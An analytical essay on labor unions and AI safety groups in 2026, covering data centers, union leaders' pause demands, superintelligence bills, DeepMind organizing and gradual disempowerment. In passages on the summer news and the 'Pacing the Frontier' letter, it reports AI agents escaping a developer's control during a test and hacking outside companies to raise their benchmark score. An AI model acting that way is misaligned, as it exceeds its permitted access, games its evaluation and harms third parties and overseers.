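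The compromise covers AI and data centers in separate sections, treating AI as a danger and data centers as a source of good jobs. AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler had told an audience in April that the debate presented "a false choice" between workers and the environment or local communities. Better rules on water and electricity can satisfy both sides of that debate, but they do nothing for people who want fewer powerful models. The federation still has to choose between that goal and the jobs that come from building more data centers.

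Chrissy Lynch of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO defended the federation's position. She told Axios that hospitals and universities would need the data centers, and that "we can build data centers responsibly". Nelson thought the resolution fell short. She wanted all the unions to meet and discuss how AI was affecting their industries.

### Would the trades oppose duties on developers?

The construction unions have opposed other data center measures besides moratoriums. Levy reports that they have worked against an Illinois proposal to make data centers supply their own energy and against ending a sales tax exemption in Virginia. Katie Muth, a Pennsylvania state senator trying to regulate data centers, said the unions "don't want to promote anything that would impede data center development". The Cleveland Building and Construction Trades Council's *Statement of Principles on Data Centers* (2026)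 calls for "sensible regulations rather than broad data center bans", but unions may not find a rule sensible if it makes building much more expensive.

A building trades union can support duties on AI developers, such as reporting dangerous models, and still want its members to build data centers. The best evidence comes from the Iron Workers, whose California district council registered support for both SB 1047 and SB 53. Neither bill limited construction. The international union's participation in the American Infrastructure Alliance is consistent with that support, since the alliance's stated business is construction.

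The district council's support doesn't show where the other trades stand, or even the rest of its own union. The council gave no reasons, and it took both positions before NABTU partnered with OpenAI and before the alliance existed. If OpenAI wanted its partners to oppose a frontier bill, it could easily raise the subject with NABTU under their agreement to cooperate on "policy development." NABTU might still refuse, because the agreement is about building and fighting over model testing would bring its members no work.

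The Michigan site shows how a conflict could begin. Sanders's bill would stop construction at The Barn on the day it took effect. A law like SB 53 would let construction continue while OpenAI's staff wrote a safety framework. A version of Sanders's bill without the halt, which kept only the requirement for federal approval before release, wouldn't mention buildings but could still reduce construction work. If the government refused to approve OpenAI's newest model a year later, OpenAI might earn less than it expected and postpone its next campus, and 2,500 people would lose work they were counting on.

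SB 1047 carried a milder version of this risk, because it barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The Iron Workers' council supported it anyway, but the building trades had less to lose then.

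## Union leaders who cite loss of control

In September 2026 Randi Weingarten, president of the teachers' union AFT, cited the safety groups' central fear as a reason to regulate AI. She wrote that warnings of rogue AI agents dominating or even extinguishing humanity were "no longer the stuff of science fiction", according to VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’*. She meant systems that act on their own, whereas SAG-AFTRA's 2024 letter on SB 1047 had mentioned disasters that people would cause with AI's help. On December 1 she called for a pause in the development of dangerous frontier models, although three companies that build such models pay for her union's training academy.

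### How Weingarten's position changed

Weingarten's public worries about AI go back at least to October 2023, when AFT published the column *AI is a) powerful, b) perilous or c) both* (2023). For some time the union concentrated on its members' workplaces. Education Week (2024) reported that the union resolved at its 2024 convention to work with policymakers and developers on ethical guidelines for AI in schools, government and health care.

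In April 2026 Weingarten said at an event with Senator Bernie Sanders that people should be "in charge of society — not a robot and not a chatbot". Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026) quoted this in an account of labor's fears about robots and driverless taxis taking people's jobs, though out of context it sounds like a warning about loss of control. That spring she also wrote in *The Race Around AI* that she was not "calling for a ban on AI or a bonfire of the Chromebooks".

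The news over the summer gave her more to worry about. In late July, OpenAI reported that some of its AI agents had escaped its control during a test and hacked the website of Hugging Face, a technology company, according to *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026). Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their own agents had hacked other companies, four in Anthropic's case and one in Meta's.

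On September 15 Weingarten appeared at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, an all-day event to press Congress for curbs on AI. The Future of Life Institute organized it, and the speakers included Sanders and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). Five days later, in her AFT column *AI safety must be the priority* (2026), she urged officials to make safety "as important as innovation".

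The timing suggests that a safety group may have influenced her wording, but anyone who followed the news that summer could have come to the same concern independently.

### The December demands

On December 1, *We Must Keep Humans in Control* (Weingarten, 2026) called for an immediate pause on developing and deploying frontier systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. The pause would last until there were enforceable, independently verified safeguards. Weingarten also wants to prohibit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system modifies itself to become more capable, perhaps too quickly for people to oversee.

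She doesn't name a bill, but these demands go well beyond the frontier AI laws that unions have supported so far. SB 53 lets developers decide for themselves what would make a model too dangerous to release, while Weingarten wrote that no company should decide alone how much risk humanity must accept.

Her proposal doesn't say who would decide that a system is dangerous enough to pause. If developers decided, the pause would depend on the voluntary assurances she rejects. A compute threshold would avoid that problem but would also stop some harmless models. The ban on self-improvement also needs a clearer boundary. A company whose engineers use a model to help write its successor could say that people, not the model, were making the improvements.

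A pause could also be expensive for Weingarten's members. On September 15, the day of the assembly, AFT (2026) announced that she had asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to investigate the AI industry's heavy borrowing. The union called the financial danger an "existential threat" to its members' retirement security. Weingarten repeats this in her December essay, so she uses "existential" for both the possible end of humanity and a loss of savings.

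The two demands may conflict. Investors value AI companies on the expectation of better models, so a pause could cause the crash she fears, and pension funds would share the losses. She could reply that a later crash would be worse. Asking for the pause anyway is only slight evidence that her concern is sincere, because she doesn't discuss the conflict and may not have considered it.

A pause would probably also reduce the need for new data centers. In May, Weingarten deferred to the AFL-CIO on the data center moratorium, which the building trades opposed. She didn't explain in December how she would persuade them to support a pause.

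The essay is better evidence of her own views than of her members'. She writes "I am calling for" a pause. The main themes of the union's July convention had been the midterm elections, reading instruction and wariness of AI tools, according to *The American Federation of Teachers Has Outlined its Latest Priorities* (Sparks, 2026).

### The academy and its funders

In July 2025 the AFT announced the National Academy for AI Instruction, based in New York, to train teachers to use AI. OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic are providing $23 million over five years. Critics objected at once. Truthdig's *Randi Weingarten’s AI Betrayal* called the academy a "Trojan horse" that would give technology companies lasting influence over public education.

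Two chapter leaders in the United Federation of Teachers (UFT), the AFT's New York City affiliate, had a milder complaint. In MORE Caucus' *An Open Letter to AFT President Randi Weingarten* (2025), they wrote that the academy had started with "little input from rank-and-file members like us", but they agreed with Weingarten that educators should make sure AI serves students.

In an email to members, the AFT replied that teachers had helped design the curriculum and test the tools. Weingarten also argued that if educators stayed away, people with other priorities would shape the technology. "We're choosing the GPS system, not the driverless car," she said, according to Education International, the global federation of teachers' unions. These replies answer only part of the criticism. A company can benefit from thousands of teachers learning to use its product, even if it never edits a lesson.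 It can also gain from its association with a trusted union, whatever the teachers learn.

Weingarten's later statements are a better defense, because they suggest that the companies' funding has not made her union friendly to them so far. In a May 2026 speech, she called for restrictions on AI tools for students and described classroom technology as "a huge experiment on kids" (Sparks, 2026). By December she wanted to pause some of the work her funders' businesses depend on.

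A skeptic could reply that these statements do her funders very little harm. No company has to stop training a model because a union president asks it to, and some technology executives were themselves calling for action at the United Nations by the time she published her September column or within days of it. The money might instead affect decisions that outsiders can't see, such as how much staff time the union spends lobbying for a pause. A year of lobbying for a particular bill would therefore be better evidence of the union's independence than another essay.

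The union has meanwhile used its access to negotiate contracts. On September 8 the AFT, the UFT and Microsoft announced a "National AI Safety & Privacy Standard" for schools, which the AFT described as legally enforceable and the result of months of intense negotiations (AFT, 2026). On November 9 the AFT announced a binding agreement with Anthropic that covers thousands of schools (AFT, 2026). Weingarten said companies that want to sell to classrooms must accept independent certification of their commitments on student data, safety and accountability.

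The far-left World Socialist Web Site objected in *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026) that the union had signed the standard with a company that funds the union's academy. That is a fair reason to read the terms carefully, but it doesn't prove they are weak, since unions routinely sign enforceable agreements with the companies that pay their members.

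Weingarten presents the school standard as a precedent for frontier AI rules because both rely on binding promises and outside checks. The comparison works better for privacy than for loss of control. A school can drop a supplier that misuses students' data, but canceling a contract would not stop a model that has already escaped its developer's control.

### A declaration against superintelligence

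Other labor organizations have joined the AFT in warning about loss of control. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute issued *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a list of 33 principles. Its supporters include the AFT, SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute. Attack of the Fanboy, citing NBC News, reports that the AFT also helped draft it.

The declaration calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, usually understood as AI that far exceeds human abilities in nearly every field. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and the public strongly supported doing so. The declaration would also require powerful systems to have an off-switch and forbid designing systems to copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown. An independent body would review a highly autonomous system before development began if it was not obvious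 that people could control it.

These are safety groups' demands, and the text offers workers little. It warns of a "race to replace" people in most jobs and says that decisions about how AI transforms work need democratic support and that the benefits of AI should be shared broadly. But it doesn't mention unions, collective bargaining or automated firing. The Future of Life Institute similarly supported labor that spring by signing the letter to Congress about workers.

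The three labor bodies' support for the declaration is better evidence of shared aims than a union's listed support for SB 53, which can appeal to anyone who wants technology companies to disclose more. A ban on superintelligence makes sense mainly to people who think superintelligence is possible and dangerous, though a union could also want it to protect jobs.

Signing the declaration was still easy because it doesn't require organizations to do anything. More than two hundred have endorsed it, including a Christian school and the Arizona Green Party. The AFL-CIO's signature came from its Tech Institute rather than from a vote of its affiliates.

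Besides SAG-AFTRA itself, its general counsel, Jeffrey Bennett, and several members of its Los Angeles local board individually endorsed the declaration. The union had written to Newsom about bioweapons eighteen months earlier, so its interest in catastrophic risk outlasted SB 1047.

### Sanders's superintelligence bill

In August 2026, Sanders wrote to the heads of three leading AI companies that they were losing control of their technology. He asked them to pause and to "stop building machines that humans cannot control" (Obeidallah, 2026, *If you don’t think AI can wipe out humanity*).

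On September 23, Sanders presented a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The bill is separate from his data center moratorium, and construction unions would have less reason to fight it because a ban on superintelligence would not itself halt building. They might still object if investors responded by canceling data centers.

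The permanent ban in Sanders's bill goes further than the declaration, which would allow superintelligence once scientists and the public were satisfied. A union that signed the declaration could therefore oppose the bill without contradicting itself. It might, for instance, want to leave room for medical advances that only a very capable system could make. Safety groups that hope to build superintelligence safely one day would also have difficulty supporting the bill.

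Any such ban also needs a way to recognize superintelligence before anyone builds it. A new department with its own technical staff could set limits on computing power or particular abilities and revise them as models changed, which Congress would find difficult to do by passing a new law each time.

It is unclear which unions, if any, have endorsed or opposed the bill. Weingarten made some similar demands in her essay ten weeks after the announcement, but she didn't tie them to the bill. National Nurses United had endorsed Sanders's moratorium bill, but for reasons that had little to do with extinction, so its endorsement doesn't show that the nurses would campaign against superintelligence.

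### Demands on candidates

In an October letter, a month before the midterm elections, Guardrails Action and allied progressive groups warned politicians to expect "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to AI safety regulations, according to *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026). It is unclear whether any union signed the letter.

A union's signature would have mattered because unions can mobilize their members. At its July convention, the AFT was already urging educators to knock on doors for candidates and monitor polling places. The AFL-CIO and its state federations have threatened similar mobilization over AI, but they tied those threats to workplace laws, such as bills against "robot-bosses". A politician could have met labor's conditions by supporting human review of firings, even while opposing every frontier AI safety bill.

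If unions added frontier safety to those conditions, they would be using political influence that could otherwise protect jobs. That would be much stronger evidence of conviction than signing a declaration.

### How common these statements are

Union statements about extinction or loss of control are still rare compared with those about jobs, surveillance and discrimination. The table compares eight documents that unions or their leaders wrote or endorsed between 2024 and 2026.

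| Document | Work and workers' rights | Extinction or loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| TUC draft bill, April 2024 | Main subject | None |
| SAG-AFTRA letter on SB 1047, September 2024 | Deepfakes and stolen likenesses | Bioweapons and cyberattacks, but not loss of control |
| Union letter to the Senate, June 2025 | Main subject | None |
| AFL-CIO national platform, fall 2025 | Main subject | None |
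| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, March 2026 | Brief | Superintelligence, shutdown and self-improvement |
| Letter on workers to Congress, April 2026 | Main subject | None |
| AFL-CIO convention resolution on AI, June 2026 | Main subject | A general reference to "potentially dangerous technologies" |
| Weingarten's essay, December 2026 | Brief | Main subject |

Only two of the eight documents discuss loss of control, and a safety group issued one of those. The list is not exhaustive, and unions in other countries may have passed their own resolutions. But it includes the AFL-CIO's main statements of what it wants on AI, and the federation would probably have mentioned loss of control there if it were a top concern.

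Labor's events have also emphasized jobs. In March 2026, the AFL-CIO brought union leaders and members of Congress together in Washington to discuss how to respond as AI threatens to displace workers, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Schism Grips Washington as Tech, Labor Vie for Upper Hand* (2026). The AFL-CIO Tech Institute endorsed the declaration the same month, so some of the federation's staff were willing to support a ban on superintelligence while its leaders campaigned about jobs.

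Casual remarks, such as Lorena Gonzalez's about an existential threat to humanity, are harder to classify than Weingarten's December essay. Her essay includes both a warning and a demand that governments stop companies from building certain systems, and a rule protecting teachers' jobs would not satisfy that demand.

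## The arguments for and against a lasting alliance

Randi Weingarten, the president of one union, adopted the safety groups' central demand. Alex McCoy, who recruits left-wing allies for the political group Humans First, thinks workers in general could become allies of the safety groups because both face the same opponent. Others expect the alliance to end as soon as the two sides have to write a major bill together.

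### The case for shared aims

In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, McCoy calls jobs, surveillance and data centers the "symptoms" that bring people out to protest. McCoy sees the underlying problem as a small group of billionaire investors and executives who answer to nobody. On this view, a nurse who wants to know why software cut her shifts and a researcher who wants outsiders to test a new model both want a check on decisions that companies prefer to make alone.

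Some of the shared texts support McCoy's argument. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which three labor bodies endorsed, says that when an AI system causes harm, people should be able to find out why and who is responsible. Dismissed workers need that information to appeal, and accident investigators need it to prevent similar accidents.

But unions and AI safety groups often complain about different companies. The employers that fire people based on a program's output are usually warehouses, hospitals or call centers, and safety groups have no complaint against them. An outside check on OpenAI's models would do little for a hospital clerk whose employer uses simple scoring software. Both complaints do apply to Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which develop AI and also manage huge workforces.

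Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, has a different objection. He told Transformer that a popular movement that tries to address everyone's concerns will end up dropping existential risk, which he thinks should be its main concern. A 2025 Seismic poll offers some support for this, since existential risk ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. But Transformer concludes from the same poll that a cause with so little support of its own may need a coalition to get into legislation at all.

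Each side has some evidence from the past two years. No union is known to have asked legislators to remove any provisions on catastrophic risk from SB 53, which counts slightly against Leicht's view. But when labor wrote the text, as it did for the April 2026 letter to Congress that the Economic Policy Institute helped lead, it did not mention extinction or loss of control, and Encode signed anyway. Nobody has yet tested either view on a federal bill that a broad coalition had a real chance of passing.

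Unions and safety groups also both need employees who can speak up. In *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, Steinhorn (2026) interviewed Sofia Liguori, a researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind over its military contracts. Liguori said AI regulation can't succeed unless workers have the power to speak, because they see the technology change before anyone else. Safety groups agree, and both of Scott Wiener's bills protected whistleblowers.

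Unions and safety groups may still differ over how many people to protect. A safety group can learn most of what it needs from a few well-placed employees, while a union wants to protect everyone an employer might punish. The sponsors of SB 53 accepted a law that mainly covers safety staff. This is decent evidence that safety groups will trade away this common interest sooner than a union would, although unions also gave up protections for contractors in their own bill.

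### How people could lose their leverage

Unions know that employers listen to people who can stop the work. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend that idea to whole societies. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer these institutions deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The institutions also need people to function, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. The second reason is easy to overlook because no economy has ever been able to do without people.

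In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and pay for labor has made up around 60 percent of it for more than a century. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people get that money by working.

AI could break that link. Once it does a job better and more cheaply, companies that keep employing people for that job lose business to those that don't, so even reluctant employers replace their workers. Strikes then cost employers little. People who lose their wages also lose influence as customers, and companies increasingly produce for the people or entities that still have money to spend.

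Governments could change in a similar way. Kulveit and colleagues compare them with rentier states, which get most of their revenue from oil or other sources that depend little on their citizens' work. Such states need their taxpayers less and tend to be less responsive to them. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to pay for schools or tolerate protest. AI could also replace some of the police and officials who might have refused an order. Companies that grew rich from AI could spend more on shaping laws and public opinion, which would help them replace more people.

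A strike by a city's bus drivers shows how a union might experience automation. Today the strike leaves commuters stranded, so the city has to negotiate. Once driverless buses can cover the routes, commuters can still get to work during a strike, and the city no longer has to negotiate. The drivers can still vote, but the bus company has more money to spend on the next council election.

In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably on investments or government payments but decide very little. In the worse one, AI systems outcompete them for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities. Either outcome could happen even if every system did what its owner asked and no model deceived its developer or escaped.

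Some of this argument rests on evidence. Researchers have studied rentier states for decades, and strikes tend to fail when an employer has a good substitute for the strikers. But the claims that AI will replace people in nearly all work and that governments will then neglect them are predictions. Norway casts doubt on the second, because it became rich from oil and remained a democracy with generous public services. It already had strong institutions when it found the oil, and many countries have them today.

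Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, every feedback makes matters worse and society slides toward catastrophe without serious opposition. He thinks history makes this unlikely. Writers have already gone on strike over AI, and many of the workers it now threatens are skilled professionals who may find it easier to organize than earlier victims of automation did. If he is right, unions are one source of resistance that Kulveit and colleagues underestimate.

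This reply has a timing problem. A strike works only while the employer needs the strikers, so resistance has to succeed before employers have replaced too many workers. Jedlička's own examples include the Luddites and the Swing rioters, who broke machines in early nineteenth-century England, often with only short-lived effects. He also expects the industry to gain a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose livelihoods depend on it, including workers who provide its infrastructure. Electricians who wire data centers would fit that description.

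A union that accepts the argument about leverage has its own reason to fear advanced AI, one that doesn't depend on safety groups. But it doesn't yet have a bill to support, because SB 53 covers catastrophes that happen in a single incident, while people would lose their leverage over many years. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this, and say that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough.

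### The case for tactical overlap

Labor's long-standing remedy for a loss of leverage is collective bargaining. Margaret Poydock and Samantha Sanders make the case for it in the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, published on November 30, 2026, with the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and two other groups. They argue that workers need "countervailing power" because employers are introducing AI into a labor market that already favors them. They say workers know best how AI affects their jobs, and unions let them win the protections they need. Some contracts already limit surveillance or protect members from displacement. They ask Congress to strengthen bargaining through bills such as the PRO Act, which would make unions easier to form and would penalize employers who break labor law.

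The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening* blames slow wage growth on policies that weakened workers, and says people too often invoke technology as a distraction from those policies. Celine McNicholas, the institute's policy director, warned in an institute press release that exploitative employers would benefit if advocates concentrated on AI and neglected broader reforms.

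This diagnosis would call for much the same remedy if the new technology were something other than AI. Safety groups would want to test models and limit what companies build even if every worker had a union. This difference in remedies is one of the better-documented arguments that the overlap is tactical, because both sides have published what they want.

Safety testing and job protection address different problems. A hospital chain could buy a model that never disobeys and in which outside experts have found no dangerous abilities, then have it take over the billing department. The safety tests would have worked, but 300 clerks would lose their jobs. A contract could instead guarantee the clerks' work for ten years, but it would do nothing to stop another model from escaping its developer.

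Kulveit and colleagues give the best answer to this example. If human leverage depends on human labor, replacing the clerks is a small step toward a danger that safety groups should care about, even if the model is perfectly obedient. A safety group that accepts this can't dismiss the billing department's job losses as outside its concerns, though a group concerned only with bioweapons and escaped models still can.

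Unions also have reason to wonder how independent the safety groups are of AI companies. Anthropic lobbied for SB 53 alongside the bill's sponsors, and many people in AI safety have worked for the companies they want to restrain. Daniel Filan, a researcher quoted by Transformer, compared this to finding that people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies. Transformer also quotes a former Biden official who said that people on the left in Washington regard effective altruists, whose philanthropic movement is closely tied to AI safety, as "the devil".

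Three AI companies fund the teachers' union's training academy, and OpenAI has funded training for the building trades, so company support separates unions from safety groups less clearly than the critics suggest. If accepting such support makes an ally unreliable, safety groups have as much reason to doubt the unions as the unions have to doubt them.

Jacobin proposed that the construction unions use public opposition to data centers to demand safety, job protection and a share of the profits from AI companies. The unions have the leverage, but nothing in the agreements they have announced suggests that they asked for safer models.

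### Organizing inside AI companies

The division between bargaining and safety might disappear in a union of people who build the models. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Unions for AI safety?* suggests that such a union could demand a pause or slower development, and that its members would be hard to replace. If the union covered several AI companies, none of them would have to slow down alone.

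The most advanced union drive is at Google DeepMind in the UK. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relays a report from WIRED, staff chose the Communication Workers Union and Unite to represent them jointly. Talks about voluntary recognition went badly. John Chadfield of the Communication Workers Union said management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while the company said it had acted in good faith. On November 12, 2026, the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. WIRED put the number of staff covered at about 1,000. Steinhorn put it at 1,200 and wrote on December 1 that they would vote soon.

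Steinhorn found that much of the drive came from anger over the Israeli military's use of DeepMind's technology in Gaza, and that some staff also feared helping authoritarian governments. The drive did not start over pay. The workers want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds, especially ones that would let armies automate killing or help governments spy on people.

Liguori resigned because she thought the contracts lacked proper human oversight of decisions to kill. Workplace bills also call for human oversight when they require a person to check a firing, as do safety groups when they ask developers to keep the ability to shut a model down. The concerns are not identical, since a weapon that kills its user's intended targets is not out of control in the safety groups' sense. But they are closely related at DeepMind, where workers raised theirs without being asked to support anyone's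 bill.

British law may keep the union from bargaining over which contracts or technologies its members work on. DeepMind argues that staff can negotiate about matters such as holiday pay and hours, but not about those choices. That position has a good deal of support in British law. When the Central Arbitration Committee orders an employer to recognize a union, the employer has to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, and anything else depends on an agreement between the two sides. Staff could therefore win a recognition ballot without gaining the bargaining right they formed the union to get.

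They have made more progress on speech. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that frustration was growing in London over contract terms that limit what staff can say. Liguori published her own contract, which barred her from disparaging DeepMind for life, and Steinhorn writes that the company now plans to amend such clauses in existing contracts. Steinhorn credits the change to Liguori's public campaign, so it is better evidence that whistleblowing works than that collective bargaining does.

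Other organizing at Google has had more ordinary aims. In July, union leaders gave Sundar Pichai and three other executives a petition for layoff protections signed by 4,500 workers, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). In Britain, a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces, and *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reported that Google would let a third union, Prospect, recruit there.

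American staff would face more obstacles. The essay *what if ai safety employees unionised* lists several:

- Employers must bargain over pay, hours and other terms of employment, which probably don't include a decision to train a more dangerous model.
- Supervisors have no legal right to bargain through a union, which could exclude many people who lead research teams.
- Many researchers depend on work visas or hold shares that they would lose by leaving.
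- Employers can permanently replace workers who strike over economic demands.

A commenter replied that contracts could protect visas and shares, and that leading a team doesn't automatically make someone a supervisor. The essay's author became more optimistic after reading a response by Matt Bruenig, who writes about labor law.

As an alternative, the essay proposes that staff sign identical pledges to resign if their company crosses certain lines. A third party would keep the names secret and tell the company how many had signed. The company would then have a reason to look for loopholes in the pledge, and staff who resigned would lose their influence inside the company.

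A union of AI workers also might not put safety first. A commenter on *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?* doubts that workers would care more about it than managers do. Google's layoff petition doesn't settle the question, since people can want both secure jobs and safe models. But employees with shares in their company could lose a lot of money from a pause, and a union has to represent them too.

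AI workers may not have bargaining power for long. Liguori told Steinhorn that the companies "cannot afford strikes" because their systems need constant work, and DeepMind has had no layoffs in years. Staff told Steinhorn that they should organize now, before companies claim that automation can replace researchers too. This loss of bargaining power is how the mechanism in *Gradual Disempowerment* might apply to the people who build AI.

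### A letter their bosses signed

Employees of AI developers, not a union, published the letter *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents did so to improve their score on a cybersecurity test and also hacked a second company, Modal Labs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training.

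A week later, 1,134 employees of the leading developers signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The letter had 1,324 signatures by early August, according to the programmer Simon Willison. The signatories asked for the ability to slow development if necessary, but did not call for a pause.

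Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the open letter with several of his cofounders, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI endorsed the idea in a statement that the blogger Zvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories asked their employers for nothing and did not threaten to stop work. Union demands, by contrast, usually require concessions from the employer, and few chief executives sign them.

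The letter is good evidence that many AI workers share the safety groups' worries, but poor evidence that they would strike over them or that they see themselves as part of the labor movement. They appealed to the government because a company that slows down alone may fall behind. A union at one developer would have the same problem, and a union across all developers would have to start almost from nothing, since only 3.7 percent of American computer and mathematical workers are in unions, according to the official figures Steinhorn cites.

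### The BlueGreen Alliance and Keystone XL

American unions have previously tried a lasting alliance with a movement whose victories can put their members out of work. The United Steelworkers and the Sierra Club founded the BlueGreen Alliance in 2006, and other unions and environmental groups joined them. They campaigned for clean energy jobs and for protection from toxic chemicals, which harm both factory workers and people who live nearby.

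The Laborers' International Union, which represents construction workers, left the BlueGreen Alliance over the Keystone XL pipeline in January 2012, within days of President Obama rejecting the pipeline's permit. The pipeline would have carried oil from Canada toward refineries on the Gulf Coast, and its developer had agreed to use union labor. Environmental groups had made stopping it one of their main causes. The alliance took no position, but some unions sided with the environmentalists.

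The rest of the alliance survived. It later campaigned for the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which gives clean energy projects much larger tax credits if they pay prevailing wages and employ apprentices. In 2013 the AFL-CIO's leaders looked for a compromise by calling for more pipelines without naming Keystone XL. The AFL-CIO later looked for a compromise on data centers too.

| | BlueGreen Alliance | Unions and AI safety groups |
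|---|---|---|
| Organization | A permanent body with its own staff | Joint letters and separate support for the same bills |
| Work it can offer construction unions | Wind farms, solar plants, building repairs | Very little |
| Project that divides labor | Keystone XL | Data centers |
| Union members who might gain from slowing the industry | Those exposed to pollution | Those whom AI might replace |

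The comparison suggests that an alliance can lose a construction union over one project and still pass laws ten years later. Neutrality also seems to offer limited protection, because the Laborers left over other members' actions. The unions and safety groups have no joint organization to leave, so a quarrel would do less visible damage, but they also have no staff whose job is to repair the damage.

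Safety groups are worse placed than environmentalists to offer construction workers alternative jobs. An environmental group that opposes a pipeline can support a wind farm that employs some of the same trades. A safety group that wants fewer data centers has no comparable project to offer electricians, since testing models requires few people and little electrical work.

Safety groups also have an advantage over the opponents of the Keystone XL pipeline. Few union members expected the pipeline to take their jobs, while many clerks, writers and nurses fear that AI will take theirs. Slowing AI development could therefore win more support within labor than opposing the pipeline did. It is still only a prediction that those members would stand by the safety groups against the building trades.
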